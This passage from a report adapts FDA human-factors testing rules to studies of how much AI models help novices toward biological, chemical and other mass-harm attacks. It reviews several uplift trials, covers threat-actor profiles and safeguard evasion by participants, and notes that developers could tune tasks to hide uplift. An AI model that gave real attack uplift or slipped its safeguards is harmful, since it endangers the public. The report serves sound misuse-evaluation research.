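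The researchers had also misjudged which steps would be hard. From pilot work, they had expected unaided success rates of 53% for cell culture, 58.5% for cloning and 42% for virus production. The cell culture estimate was about right, but the other two were more than three times too high. A separate group of specialists and skilled forecasters did somewhat better on the whole sequence, predicting that 12% of novices would succeed without AI models and 27% with them. Both predictions were still far too high, especially the one for novices with AI help.

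### Why the tasks and the sequence disagree

Success rates were higher with AI models for four of the five tasks, but lower for the core sequence. Multiplying the success-rate ratios for cell culture, cloning and virus production gives 1.62, but the observed ratio for the sequence was 0.79.

Some of this gap is probably luck. If two more people in the AI arm had completed the sequence, that arm's completion rate would have been higher than the control arm's. But task and sequence results can disagree even in a much larger trial, because people who succeed at only one or two of the three tasks count toward the task results but not the sequence result.

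Nine people in the control arm succeeded at virus production, and five of them also succeeded at cloning. With AI models, 14 people succeeded at virus production, but only four of them also succeeded at cloning. The AI arm had more successes at virus production and fewer people with both. (Everyone who produced the virus had already passed cell culture, so success at both tasks meant completing the sequence.)

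In both arms, the successes clustered in the same people. If cloning and virus production had been independent, about two people in each arm would have completed the sequence. The actual numbers were five and four. Hong and colleagues had allowed for some clustering in their plans, assuming a correlation of $\rho = 0.40$ between success at cell culture and success at virus production. For two steps A and B, the chance of completing both is then:

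$$P(A \text{ and } B) = s_A s_B + \rho\sqrt{s_A(1-s_A)\,s_B(1-s_B)}$$

With their assumed rates for the control arm, this gives a 32% chance of success on both tasks, compared with 22% from simple multiplication. Multiplying by the assumed 58.5% for cloning gives the 18.8% they used for the whole sequence, compared with 13.0% if the steps were independent. For the AI arm they used 40.4%, compared with 31.2% for independent steps. The correlation raises both arms' success rates but lowers the ratio between them from 2.4 to 2.1, so a researcher who assumes independence will tend to expect too few successes and too large an uplift ratio.

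The task results also overlap, because only people who had succeeded at cell culture could attempt virus production. An AI model that helped with cell culture would therefore raise the number who produced the virus even if it gave no further help. In the control arm, 9 of the 42 who passed cell culture went on to produce the virus (21%), compared with 14 of 53 in the AI arm (26%). The ratio of 1.54 for virus production is the product of 1.25 for cell culture and 1.23 for everything after it, so about half of the apparent uplift came from cell culture.

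Looking only at people who reach a step removes this overlap but creates another problem. Suppose 50 of 100 people pass step A unaided, and 20 of them go on to pass step B. An AI model helps 30 weaker people pass step A as well, but only 3 of them pass step B. Success at B among those who reach it falls from 40% to 29%, which makes the AI model look harmful even though the number who pass both steps has risen from 20 to 23. This can happen because random assignment makes the arms comparable at the start, but not among the people who reach a later step.

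Researchers can avoid this by letting everyone attempt each limiting step with ready-made materials, whether or not they passed earlier steps. The trial did this between cloning and virus production, but not between cell culture and virus production. Participants could choose how to divide their time between the open tasks, so if using an AI model led them to persist with one task, it could have reduced their success at another.

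### What each result can support

The sequence result is the closest measure of real misuse, since a person who completes only two of the three tasks has no virus. It supports the claim that access to these AI models didn't produce a very large increase in the number of lone novices who finished within eight weeks, but it doesn't show that there was no uplift. The confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI models cutting success to about a quarter or more than doubling it. With only nine completions in the whole trial, the study had little power to distinguish between these possibilities.

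Participants succeed more often at individual tasks than at the whole sequence, and results by task can show where an AI model helps. A developer could learn from them, for example, that guidance on cell culture deserves attention. But researchers can't multiply the success rates for each task to estimate success on the whole sequence unless they also know to what extent the same people succeed at each one.

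Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, allowing for differences in participants' skill. They estimated that AI models multiplied success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability of some improvement. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so these estimates are best treated as hypotheses to test in the next trial.

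They describe the uplift per task as "likely modest" and say that the interval excludes effects above about 2.6 times. A modest effect per task may not be modest across a sequence of tasks. If the success rate at each of five independent steps were multiplied by 1.42, the success rate for the whole sequence would be multiplied by 5.8. The trial's sequence gave a much lower estimate, which is some evidence against compounding on that scale, but it had only three steps, one of which showed no benefit.

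Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 smaller steps and found that, for 21 of them, more people in the AI arm reached the step. This suggests that the AI models helped people get started and keep going. The 21 results are weaker evidence than 21 independent ones would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the ones before it, so an early lead carries forward.

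The trial leaves out other obstacles that could hinder a real attacker, including acquiring materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the tasks into one project. It used AI models from mid-2025, and GPT-5 became available partway through. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

A developer still needs a rule for how much uplift is too much, and must choose whether to apply it to single steps, the whole sequence or both. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) applies its rule to both. In the study, 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, with or without a pre-release AI model. Specialists who didn't know which plans had AI help scored each stage and the plan as a whole.

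Under the main criterion, uplift is material if any single score shows a statistically significant rise of at least 10% of its scale. This has to happen both when people write a plan with the AI model from the start and when they use it to revise an earlier plan. Only the radiological plans met the criterion. The developer then added safeguards, and in a retest the AI model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

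Because a ten-point rise at one stage is enough to trigger it, the rule can catch a dangerous improvement that disappears in an overall score. But it treats all ten-point rises the same. Raising the chance of completing a stage from 85% to 95% multiplies overall success by only 1.12, while raising it from 5% to 15% triples overall success. The rule also misses some large increases. A rise from 2% to 8% at one stage quadruples overall success but falls short of ten points. A rise from 50% to 58% at each of five stages more than doubles the chance of finishing, from 3.1% to 6.6%, without triggering the rule for any stage or for the whole plan.

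A rule based on ratios would catch these cases but would be hard to apply to written plans. Nobody carried out the plans that Gupta and colleagues collected, so every probability was a specialist's estimate, and a specialist can hardly tell a 2% chance from an 8% one by reading a plan. Ratios are more useful when researchers can count the people who complete a limiting step.

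## Development tests, the final validation test and retesting after changes

After identifying a device's critical tasks, its maker watches people use early versions, fixes what goes wrong and watches again. It runs the validation test only once the design is final. Researchers can divide an uplift study in the same way, except that they use the early rounds to improve the study, not the AI model.

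### Testing while the design can still change

Human factors specialists call the early tests formative evaluations. According to Research Collective, FDA says in its August 2026 revision that they are meant to explore an interface's strengths, weaknesses and unanticipated use errors. FDA advises makers to concentrate on parts of the interface that seem likely to affect safety and parts whose design isn't settled. A maker that can't choose between a dial and a keypad for entering doses can test both. The results also help it decide how much training users need, what to put on the labels and what to include in the validation test.

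The methods can be informal. In a cognitive walk-through, a facilitator guides a participant through using the device and encourages them to think aloud. A simple mock-up may be enough. For instance, screens drawn on paper could show that people look for the dose in the wrong place. Later, the maker can let people use a working prototype more independently, perhaps on a manikin. Observers may still pause the session to discuss a problem, and they note hesitation and confusion as well as errors.

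The maker's own employees can take part in early (formative) tests, but they may know the device too well or hesitate to criticise it. FDA also warns that participants in these tests may be better trained, more capable or more careful than real users, and that a prototype may differ from the finished device in ways that affect how people use it. Formative results can therefore overstate or understate a problem, and they don't apply directly to the final design.

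After each round of development testing, the maker changes the design and tests the changes, until the device is ready for validation. Flaws are easier and cheaper to fix at this stage than after a validation test.

### The validation test and its stricter rules

FDA sets four conditions for the validation test:

- The participants represent the device's actual users.
- They perform all the critical tasks.
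- The interface represents the final design.
- The test conditions are realistic enough to represent actual use.

A realistic test may need dim lighting, several alarms at once or other work that competes for the participant's attention. For some devices no simulation is good enough. FDA points out that results from testing a home dialysis machine in a conference room might not apply to home use, so the maker may also have to test the device in actual use after the simulated testing.

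In the final validation test, participants should use the device as independently and naturally as possible, without interference from the facilitator. FDA doesn't accept having participants think aloud during this test because it doesn't reflect how people behave in actual use. A nurse who has to say "now I'm checking the units" might catch a mistake she would otherwise have made.

If real users would have the instructions at hand, participants should have them too, but nobody should tell participants to read them. The maker can also provide a telephone help line if real users would have one, but the person answering shouldn't be in the room or guide callers through the test tasks.

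Test participants should get the same training as real users. If most real users will get little or no training, participants shouldn't get any. FDA considers a test invalid if the maker has trained participants differently from real users. Because people forget, some time should pass between training and testing. An hour's lunch break is sometimes enough, but FDA recommends a gap of a day or more where forgetting could cause harm. For some home devices, participants may take the instructions away and review them as they choose.

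Makers should time a task only if they have decided in advance that speed matters clinically, as it does with a defibrillator. For other tasks, such as reading a glucose meter, a user who takes four minutes to get a correct reading has still succeeded.

Observers judge success from what participants do, because people often don't notice their own errors. They also record "close calls", in which a participant makes a potentially harmful error but recovers in time. Some essential knowledge doesn't show in behaviour. For example, a clinician may need to know that a device is dangerous in an oxygen-rich room. This can hardly be tested realistically, so the tester asks an open-ended question about it. After the tasks, participants are interviewed about errors and difficulties.

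### When a validation test turns into a development test

If several participants press the wrong button in a validation test and the maker then moves the button, the test has served as a formative evaluation. Its results describe an interface that the maker no longer plans to sell, and nobody has yet tested the new one with users. FDA makes the same point about makers who skip formative evaluation and then find design flaws during validation.

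FDA won't accept a maker's promise to fix a problem with extra training or rewritten instructions unless the maker also supplies data showing that the remedy works. It also won't accept a plan to fix a known flaw in the next version if a design change could reduce the flaw now. A design change, such as moving a button, might prevent the old error and cause another, so the maker has to test it. If the change affects only part of the device's use, the new test can be limited to that part.

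### Pilots first, then a frozen study

An uplift study can fail for reasons unrelated to the model. The instructions may be ambiguous, a reagent may be missing, or the chat interface may reject participants' photographs. Researchers can find such problems in a pilot, where they may ask participants to think aloud, coach them, and use colleagues as participants. Before the main study, they should finalize the protocol, the exact version and settings of the model, and the outcome they will measure. A hosted model can change without notice, so they may need the developer's help to keep one version available.

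Pilots also carry a risk that device makers don't face. Developers want the final result to show little or no uplift, and they could adjust the tasks until the model stops helping. Researchers acting in good faith could also bias the study by choosing tasks by their pilot results. Suppose 30% of people complete a task without the model and 50% with it. In a pilot with five people in each arm, the arm with the model would do no better than the other about 36% of the time. A team that dropped every task with no visible uplift would therefore lose many tasks where the model really does help, and keeping only the tasks with no visible uplift would be even worse. It's safer to choose tasks based on the threat and the control arm's success rate, and to ignore the difference between the arms until the main study.

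Most of FDA's rules for conducting the test also suit the main study. If staff help participants who get stuck, they may help the control arm more and hide some of the uplift. Researchers also don't need participants to think aloud, because they can save each participant's search history and conversations with the model.

Device testers let training decay before a test because a patient at home may have forgotten it. But a person planning serious harm can reread a guide to prompting at any time, so an uplift study that waits for participants to forget their training will probably understate the uplift. Researchers should let participants keep the training material throughout.

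Timing also needs a different rule. Speed could matter to an attacker who is short of money or likely to attract attention. In that case, finishing sooner counts as uplift even if the same number of people finish. Researchers should say in advance whether their threat scenario includes a deadline.

### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, published in December 2025, describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. The pilot is a useful example mostly because of what went wrong.

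Ten employees with no laboratory experience took part. The researchers randomly assigned five to use the internet and ChatGPT o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI, and encouraged them to use the model's "deep research" mode. The other five could use only non-AI resources on the internet. OpenAI provided access to the model.

The surrogate task was to get harmless laboratory bacteria to take up a supplied piece of DNA and make the protein proinsulin. It took about three days, and participants had to pass each day's work before starting the next. They worked separately under observation and had two attempts. A technician had already checked that the task worked with the materials provided. When participants got stuck, a specialist offered brief help, which could include help writing another prompt.

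On the first attempt, four people in the control arm and all five with ChatGPT passed day one. Day two was the main obstacle. Only one of the four remaining control participants and three of the five with ChatGPT passed it. Everyone who reached day three passed. The researchers then used mass spectrometry to check the samples for the protein, and samples from two of the seven people who eventually finished failed.

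The results allow at least four measures of success. The table takes the counts from the paper's record of each participant.

| Measure of success | Internet only | Internet and ChatGPT | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3.0 |
| Finished on the first attempt, protein confirmed | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 2.0 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 1.3 |
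| Finished within two attempts, protein confirmed | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1.5 |

The uplift ratio for the same ten people ranges from 1.3 to 3, depending on the outcome chosen. This is a good reason to fix the outcome in advance, since a researcher who chose it afterwards could report whichever ratio seemed most alarming or most reassuring.

None of the ratios is strong evidence, because only four people in total finished on the first attempt. If ChatGPT had made no difference, there would still have been about a 26% chance that at least three of the four were in the ChatGPT arm. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes the results as consistent with uplift but says the study was too small for statistical significance.

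The reporting is also inconsistent about how many more control participants finished on the second attempt. According to the text, one did, but the participant records and the total of three both imply two. The records also suggest that two control participants began their second attempt on day two, while everyone else who tried again started from day one. If so, the second attempt was slightly easier for the control arm.

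The most useful findings came from an earlier stage, when volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak. The researchers had expected beginners to prefer this to text, but people found it distracting. Some disliked its voice or its frequent questions, and others struggled to point the camera at their work. ChatGPT also kept telling them to press a red button that didn't exist. The researchers switched to o1, which seemed to solve these problems, although its long answers slowed people down. If they had locked the study design with the first interface, they might have measured how annoying the interface was more than how much a model can help.

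From this experience, the researchers recommend that a task have five properties, in order of importance:

1. It is safe even if participants make mistakes, so that no likely error creates a hazard.
2. It has high resolution, meaning that few or no people in the control arm can complete it.
3. It represents what someone in the chosen threat scenario would do, with similar equipment.
4. It divides into segments that participants can attempt even if they failed the one before.
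5. Its outcomes depend as little as possible on an observer's judgement. An instrument reading is better than a note that the yield looked high.

Their own task had too little resolution, because three of the five control participants finished it. The specialist's help may partly explain this, so the pilot can't show how hard the task is without it. Such help would be a serious flaw in a main study, but it was sensible in a pilot because it let participants reach the later steps and reveal problems there.

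The researchers suggest making a task harder by limiting the time, leaving out reagents or mislabelling samples. This could easily make the test unrealistic, because a model that is good at spotting mislabelled samples would show uplift on an added obstacle that a real attacker might never meet. A longer sequence seems a better way to lower the control arm's success rate. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, only 6.6% of the control arm completed the core sequence.

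### Two objections to freezing the study

One objection to freezing a model version is that the developer will soon replace it. An uplift study can take months, and by the time the results appear, people may be using a more capable model. The Los Alamos researchers conclude that running such a study for every release isn't viable.

If the model changes during a study, the result describes a mixture of models, and nobody can tell which of them helped. A finding of substantial uplift keeps some value after the model is replaced, because a more capable successor with the same safeguards probably provides at least as much. The developer therefore has reason to act without waiting for another study. A finding of no uplift becomes outdated much sooner, because the next model may provide uplift that the last one did not. Developers should therefore put an expiry condition on reassuring results,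 such as the release of a model that does clearly better on related tasks.

The other objection, which is harder to answer, is that real misusers keep improving their methods after researchers have frozen the protocol. They try new prompts, combine several models and share tricks that work. Device users change their habits too, but few are trying to get past the manufacturer's precautions.

Researchers can reduce this problem by freezing the rules but letting participants try any prompt and change tactics as often as they like. Researchers can also use the pilots to find effective ways of using the model, then teach the best of these to everyone in the main study's AI arm, so that the study doesn't measure only beginners' first attempts. The study still can't account for methods that nobody has thought of yet, so it may understate what people will manage a year later. If a much better method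 appears, the developer has to reconsider the result even though the model is the same.

### How FDA handles changed devices

A maker that changes a device already on sale has to decide whether its earlier validation test still applies. FDA wants the maker to analyse the risks of every modified part and every interaction the change affects, directly or indirectly. Any new test can focus on the affected tasks. If the maker is correcting a known problem, the tester should also show participants the old and new versions and ask whether the new one is better, whether it will prevent the error, and whether it could cause a different error.

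The May 2026 guidance deals with how much evidence the maker should send to FDA. In Category 1, the maker sends a conclusion and a short summary. In Category 2, it also describes the users, the interface and any known problems, and explains why it is sending no new validation results. Category 3 calls for a full report, including a validation test. The maker finds its category by working through four decision points:

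- Decision Point A: is this a change to a device that FDA has already authorised? A maker can also answer yes for a new device if it resembles one of its own marketed devices and the maker is relying on the human factors evidence for that device. If the answer is no, the maker skips to C.
- Decision Point B: has the maker changed the interface, the intended users, the uses, the setting, the training or the labels? If not, the submission is in Category 1.
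- Decision Point C: does a new device have critical tasks, or does a change add or affect any? If not, the submission is in Category 2.
- Decision Point D: considering the interface's history and complexity and whether the existing risk controls are adequate, should the maker send new validation results? No leads to Category 2 and yes to Category 3.

In FDA's examples from the July meeting, this works out as follows.

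| Device | A | B | C | D | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software that finds lesions in the gut, with a better detection algorithm | Yes | No | – | – | 1 |
| Implanted infusion pump with a larger reservoir | Yes | Yes | No | – | 2 |
| New single-use blood lancet | No | – | Yes | No | 2 |
| The same pump with a touchscreen programmer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |

The larger reservoir passes Decision Point B because the maker has to update the labels and software to show the new volume. But the drug's concentration, the dose calculation and how the physician programs the pump stay the same, so the change affects no critical task.

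The touchscreen, a small colour tablet with new menu icons, replaces a monochrome display. Physicians have to find and enter the same settings in an unfamiliar layout, and the pump has a history of use errors, so there is little basis for arguing that the old results are enough.

In its 2022 draft, FDA gave more detail on how a change can affect a critical task. The change might alter what users see, how they interpret it or how they physically handle the device, or it might add or remove a step. FDA also told makers to analyse the finished device as a whole, because a change in one place can affect tasks before or after it.

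That draft had no Decision Point D, so any new or affected critical task put a submission in Category 3. Strochlic (2026), in *Key Updates in the Final FDA Guidance*, says makers can now justify sending no new test results even when a change affects critical tasks, and can cite evidence they have already submitted. Strochlic, a research director at Emergo by UL, adds that her team had often made this case successfully before FDA wrote it into the guidance.

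Decision Point D requires a lot of judgement. Healthcare Human Factors lists circumstances that favour a new test, including novel technology, a new setting, recent recalls caused by use error and more severe possible harm. FDA's Anthony Maiorana said in July that these considerations have no fixed order and that their weight varies with the device. He also declined to define a complex interface, because the same device may be harder to use at home than in a hospital. Lenz expects makers and FDA to disagree sometimes, and advises makers to have their test results ready even if they don't plan to submit them.

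### The same questions for an AI model

FDA's categories determine what a device maker reports, so using them to decide whether to run a new uplift study goes beyond their purpose. The questions are still helpful, but one needs an important change.

In the lesion software example, the algorithm improves but the interface stays the same, so FDA stops at Decision Point B and asks for only a short summary. That makes sense for human factors, which is just one part of FDA's review, but it would be a serious mistake for an AI model, because a new version may look identical on screen and give much better advice about a limiting step. Developers using this logic should add the model's capabilities to the list at Decision Point B.

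At Decision Point C, the developer would ask whether a change could affect the model's help at a limiting step. At Decision Point D, it would consider earlier studies, the ways people can use the model and how well the safeguards work. The table applies both decision points to four kinds of change.

| Change | When existing or lighter evidence may be enough | When a new uplift study is worth running |
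|---|---|---|
| New model version, same interface | Good benchmarks show no gain at any limiting step | The model does clearly better at a limiting step, or no good benchmark exists |
| Stricter safeguard | A focused test shows that it blocks the help that people used to get | People get similar help in another way |
| Looser safeguard | The earlier study already tested the model without safeguards | The earlier result depended on the old safeguard |
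| New tool, such as photo upload | The tool has no bearing on any limiting step | The tool lets the model give feedback on hands-on work |

A new tool most closely resembles the pump's touchscreen, because it changes how people access a capability that may already exist. Its effect is hard to predict from a specification. For example, the Los Alamos researchers expected video and voice to help beginners but found the opposite.

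Device makers record this kind of comparison in a comparative URRA. In FDA's 2022 draft, the table first lists the existing device's tasks, possible errors, harms and severity ratings. It then describes the modified device's changes to each task, its labels or design, and its risk measures, with a final column for the maker's comments. Healthcare Human Factors reports that the final guidance keeps a similar table. An AI developer could list the steps of a harmful sequence with the success rates from the last uplift study, then add what has changed at each step and whether the change calls for a new test.

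A new release should always be compared with the last version that people tested. If each of five successive releases raises the completion rate by a fifth, no single increase looks alarming, but the fifth release's rate is about 2.5 times that of the tested model ($1.2^5 \approx 2.5$).

Retesting a model also costs more than retesting a device, because researchers need another control arm. Reusing the old one can exaggerate the new model's effect, since search engines and online tutorials may have improved in the meantime. If 10% of the original control arm succeeded and 40% of participants succeed with the new model, the model appears to quadruple the success rate. But if 20% of people would now succeed without it, it only doubles the rate. Researchers could instead compare the new model directly with the old one, which would show how much has changed between versions but not how much either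 model adds to ordinary internet access.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* proposes a cheaper approach. Researchers would run one or more large studies, perhaps through a consortium, to identify exactly where a model helps people. They would then turn those moments into a benchmark of video, text and audio to give to every new model. The benchmark would be a good screening test, but it would cover only the kinds of help that earlier models gave. A new model could pass it and still help people in a way that nobody had observed.

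### Rules for reassessing AI models

The European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) has a provision similar in purpose to FDA's Category 2. It lets developers do less work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks they have already found acceptable. For example, they may not need independent outside evaluators. A new model qualifies only if the developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm in question, it scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, and it has no known differences likely to increase the risk.

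The requirement about benchmarks addresses the problem in the lesion example, because a more capable model could fail it even with an identical interface. The requirement about other differences is also needed, because adding photo upload or loosening a safeguard could increase uplift without changing benchmark scores.

The laboratories' own rules have used different triggers. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covered significant changes in how the company deployed an existing model, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it, if those changes made earlier safety reports no longer applicable. It also covered minor updates that brought unexpectedly large gains in capability. Like Decision Point D, this depends on the developer's judgement, and the provision on minor updates applies only after someone notices the unexpected gain.

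The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which has since been replaced, called for a comprehensive assessment when a model had at least four times the effective compute of the last one assessed that way. (Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in training efficiency.) It also called for one after six months' worth of fine-tuning and better techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Counting from the last comprehensive assessment catches small changes that add up, and the six-month rule partly addresses the objection that misusers keep improving their methods. A new tool or a looser safeguard would not necessarily set off either trigger, so a developer relying on such numbers would still need a separate check for changes in how people use the model.

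## Choosing participants who stand for the real users

A device maker can generalise from a validation test only to people like those who took part. FDA therefore says the most important consideration in recruitment is that participants represent the device's intended users. Researchers who study misuse have a harder job because they can't recruit the people they are worried about.

### How device makers choose participants

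In its 2016 guidance, FDA treats users as distinct groups if their characteristics would probably change how they interact with the device, or if they do different tasks with it. Children and adults are distinct groups, and so are nurses and patients. A technician who installs a ventilator and a nurse who runs it are also in distinct groups, because they use different parts of the interface. Each group needs at least 15 participants.

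A device maker can't test a separate group for every difference between users. FDA advises concentrating on traits that could affect use of the interface, such as age, literacy, impairments and occupational specialty. The maker's earlier analysis of tasks and errors should help show which of these traits matter.

Within each group, participants should cover the range of real users. Fifteen healthy young graduates might all succeed with a glucose meter that an older patient can't read. If the condition a device treats can limit people's abilities, as diabetes can, the maker should include people with a representative range of those limits. The maker may decide not to design for those limits, but the label must then explain what abilities a user needs.

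The manufacturer's employees can help with development tests but shouldn't take part in the validation test, because they could bias the results. FDA makes an exception for devices that only employees use, such as equipment for specialised service staff.

FDA also wants participants to live in the United States. Clinical practice, units of measurement and language differ between countries, which could make the results look better or worse. For example, someone used to blood glucose readings in millimoles per litre could misjudge a reading in milligrams per decilitre. FDA considers exceptions case by case.

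### Which rules carry over to misuse

FDA's test for separating users into groups suits uplift studies well, but its rule about the range of people within each group has to be reversed. A device maker recruits people with poor eyesight or weak hands because they are the most likely to fail, and a failure could injure them. When the tasks are harmful, the danger comes from the people most likely to succeed, so the sample should include the most capable people in each group. A device maker can also use a label to exclude some users, but an AI developer's terms of use won't stop someone planning an attack.

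A developer's employees make poor participants too. They may use the model more skilfully than an outsider, which would inflate the measured uplift, or they may want a reassuring result and try less hard, which would reduce it. Researchers couldn't tell which effect was larger.

The residence rule makes less sense for misuse because an attacker may live anywhere. A study of English speakers in one country does not show whether the model helps as much, or refuses as often, in another language. The materials and equipment people can get also vary by location.

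### Describing the people of concern

Before recruiting anyone, researchers need a description of the actors that participants will represent. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, looked for such descriptions in the safety policies of twelve AI developers and found little consistency. The developer Magic describes a talented undergraduate-level programmer who spends three months and $1 million on computing. Other policies mention "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without defining them, and the Cohere, Naver and Nvidia policies don't describe an actor. Researchers could recruit someone like Magic's programmer, but "well-resourced" is too vague to guide recruitment.

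The paper, originally a master's project at Tsinghua University, proposes describing each actor by six attributes. Five of the attributes have five tiers each, and the sixth, operational infrastructure, has four. The table shows three tiers of each attribute.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | An intermediate tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (skill with AI) | Prompts models through existing interfaces | Builds tools and workflows around models | Goes beyond what the field thought possible |
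| Prior domain knowledge | None that is relevant | Some specific expertise, can plan an approach | Intuitive mastery |
| Organizational capacity | One person or a small cluster | 12 to 30 people with defined roles | Institution of 100 or more |
| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Restricted access, such as a university laboratory | Large, sustained facilities |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | $50,000 to $1 million | Over $10 million |
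| Time horizon | Under 24 hours | One week to one month | Over six months |

These tiers allow 12,500 profiles. Even with only 15 people per profile in each of two arms, a study of all of them would need 375,000 participants. Researchers should therefore follow FDA's advice and separate people only by traits likely to change their performance.

Researchers also don't have to recruit for every attribute. They need to find people with the domain knowledge, skill with AI and ability to work as a team, but they can set the infrastructure, money and time themselves by choosing the equipment, budget and deadline.

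The next table compares three profiles. The lone novice is an illustration based on the inexperienced actors described in developers' policies, and the other two are Zhang's examples. The possible volunteers for the criminal group are also illustrative.

| | Lone novice | Radicalised graduate researcher | Small criminal group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of harm | Biological | Biological | Cyber |
| Domain knowledge | Little or none | Graduate training in microbiology | General concepts, little about the target |
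| Skill with AI | Ordinary chatbot use | Little beyond ordinary chatbot use | Intermediate |
| Organization | Alone | Alone | Five people with an informal leader |
| Infrastructure | Public resources | Shared university laboratory | Commercial tools and rented infrastructure |
| Money | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 | $50,000 to $1 million |
| Time | One to six months | One to six months | One day to one week |
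| Possible volunteers | Students with no laboratory experience | Doctoral or postdoctoral researchers | Teams of programmers new to the target |

The two profiles need different tests. The graduate researcher already has most of the relevant knowledge, so Zhang suggests testing whether a model helps with planning. The criminal group knows too little about its target, so researchers should test whether a model supplies that knowledge over several sessions. If a policy described both as "moderately capable", researchers might give them the same test.

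The paper's ratings don't always match its descriptions. The paper describes the graduate researcher as having minimal experience beyond consumer chatbots, which fits the lowest tier of AI skill, but rates them in the second tier, which is for people who run their own models. The criminal group's AI rating is also one tier too high for its description. Two laboratories using the taxonomy would probably disagree in similar ways, so it would be sensible to have two people rate each profile independently.

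When volunteers lack knowledge that the actor would have, researchers can supply some of it. Zhang suggests giving volunteers prepared subtasks, so that they don't fail at a step the actor could manage without AI. This is cheaper than recruiting microbiologists, but it works only for knowledge that someone can write down, so a novice given a correct plan would still lack the skill to carry it out at the bench.

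### Who has taken part so far

Zhang doesn't place existing uplift studies in the tiers, but their published descriptions allow a rough classification. The table includes a study by Scale AI, a data and evaluation company, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and university partners. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, report its results. (The lead author is a different Zhang.)

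| Study | Domain knowledge | Setting | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Lowest two tiers | Supplied laboratory | Eight weeks |
| Los Alamos pilot | Lowest tier | Supplied laboratory | About three days per attempt |
| Gupta and colleagues | Mostly second tier | Written plans | One or two days |
| Zhang and colleagues | Lowest two tiers | Questions and coding tasks | Up to 13 hours per task |

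In all four studies, people with little relevant knowledge worked alone. None measured how much AI helps a trained specialist, so they leave the radicalised graduate researcher almost untested. Gupta and colleagues describe an earlier RAND study of teams, which gave some red-team cells a language model for planning a biological attack and others only the internet. It found no significant difference in the quality of their plans (P = 0.64), but it had just 15 cells and used models from summer 2023.

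Gupta and colleagues defined their participants with unusual precision. For the chemical scenarios, people needed at least one college-level course in chemistry or a related subject but couldn't have completed a degree in it. The biological and radiological scenarios had similar limits. Another research team could use these rules to recruit the same kind of people, which it couldn't do with only the word "novice". The nuclear scenarios had no such minimum, though, so comparing their results with the chemical ones also means comparing different kinds of people.

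### Novices with several AI models

Zhang and colleagues recruited 57 people whose self-reported backgrounds made them novices in biology. Ten of them, mostly from fields such as English, film and psychology, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without AI models. The other 47 had backgrounds in science or technology and could program in Python. The researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without AI, and each typically completed one coding task.

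The tasks came from eight benchmarks covering subjects such as laboratory troubleshooting, DNA sequences and virology. Participants had 90 minutes for most of the multiple-choice questions and up to 13 hours for the longest coding task. With AI access, they could use several models together, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Without it, they could search the internet but had to avoid AI-generated search summaries.

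The headline result is that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct answer and not the share of answers that are correct. The adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. Taking the second figure as 18% gives:

$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{0.18/0.82}{0.05/0.95} \approx 4.2 \qquad \text{ratio of accuracies} = \frac{0.18}{0.05} = 3.6$$

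Novices with AI gave about three and a half times as many correct answers as novices without it, and they scored higher on seven of the eight benchmarks. On a test of troubleshooting in virology, novices averaged 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts using only the internet averaged 22.2%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may overstate how well the novices did relative to them.

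The exception was a long virology task, on which the control arm averaged 58% and the AI arm 53%. The researchers had given all participants the key paper, and they suspect this removed the need for a literature search that a model could have helped with. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions.

On most benchmarks, the best model alone outscored novices using AI. On a molecular biology test, for instance, models alone scored 49% and novices with AI scored 25%. Many participants could therefore have improved their scores by trusting the model more. The reverse was true on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, where novices with AI scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model is particularly useful on that benchmark. A simpler explanation may be that a few participants had found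 some of the questions posted in full online.

The study has several other limits:

- Ten people supplied all the answers to the written and multiple-choice questions. Hundreds of answers can't show how much the results would vary with a different ten people.
- Those ten could carry over what they learned with AI to later tasks without it, which would make the uplift look smaller.
- Some participants had experience in evaluating or prompting models, so they were novices in biology but not necessarily in AI.
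- Everything took place on a computer, and the results say nothing direct about laboratory skill.

The claim about safeguards is weaker than the claim about accuracy. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty getting past safeguards. That figure comes from an automated analysis of what participants wrote, and someone who never triggered a safeguard would have had nothing to write about. The percentages in the analysis also fit 77 cases, but the study had only 57 people, so the analysis probably counts some people more than once.

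### How volunteers differ from attackers

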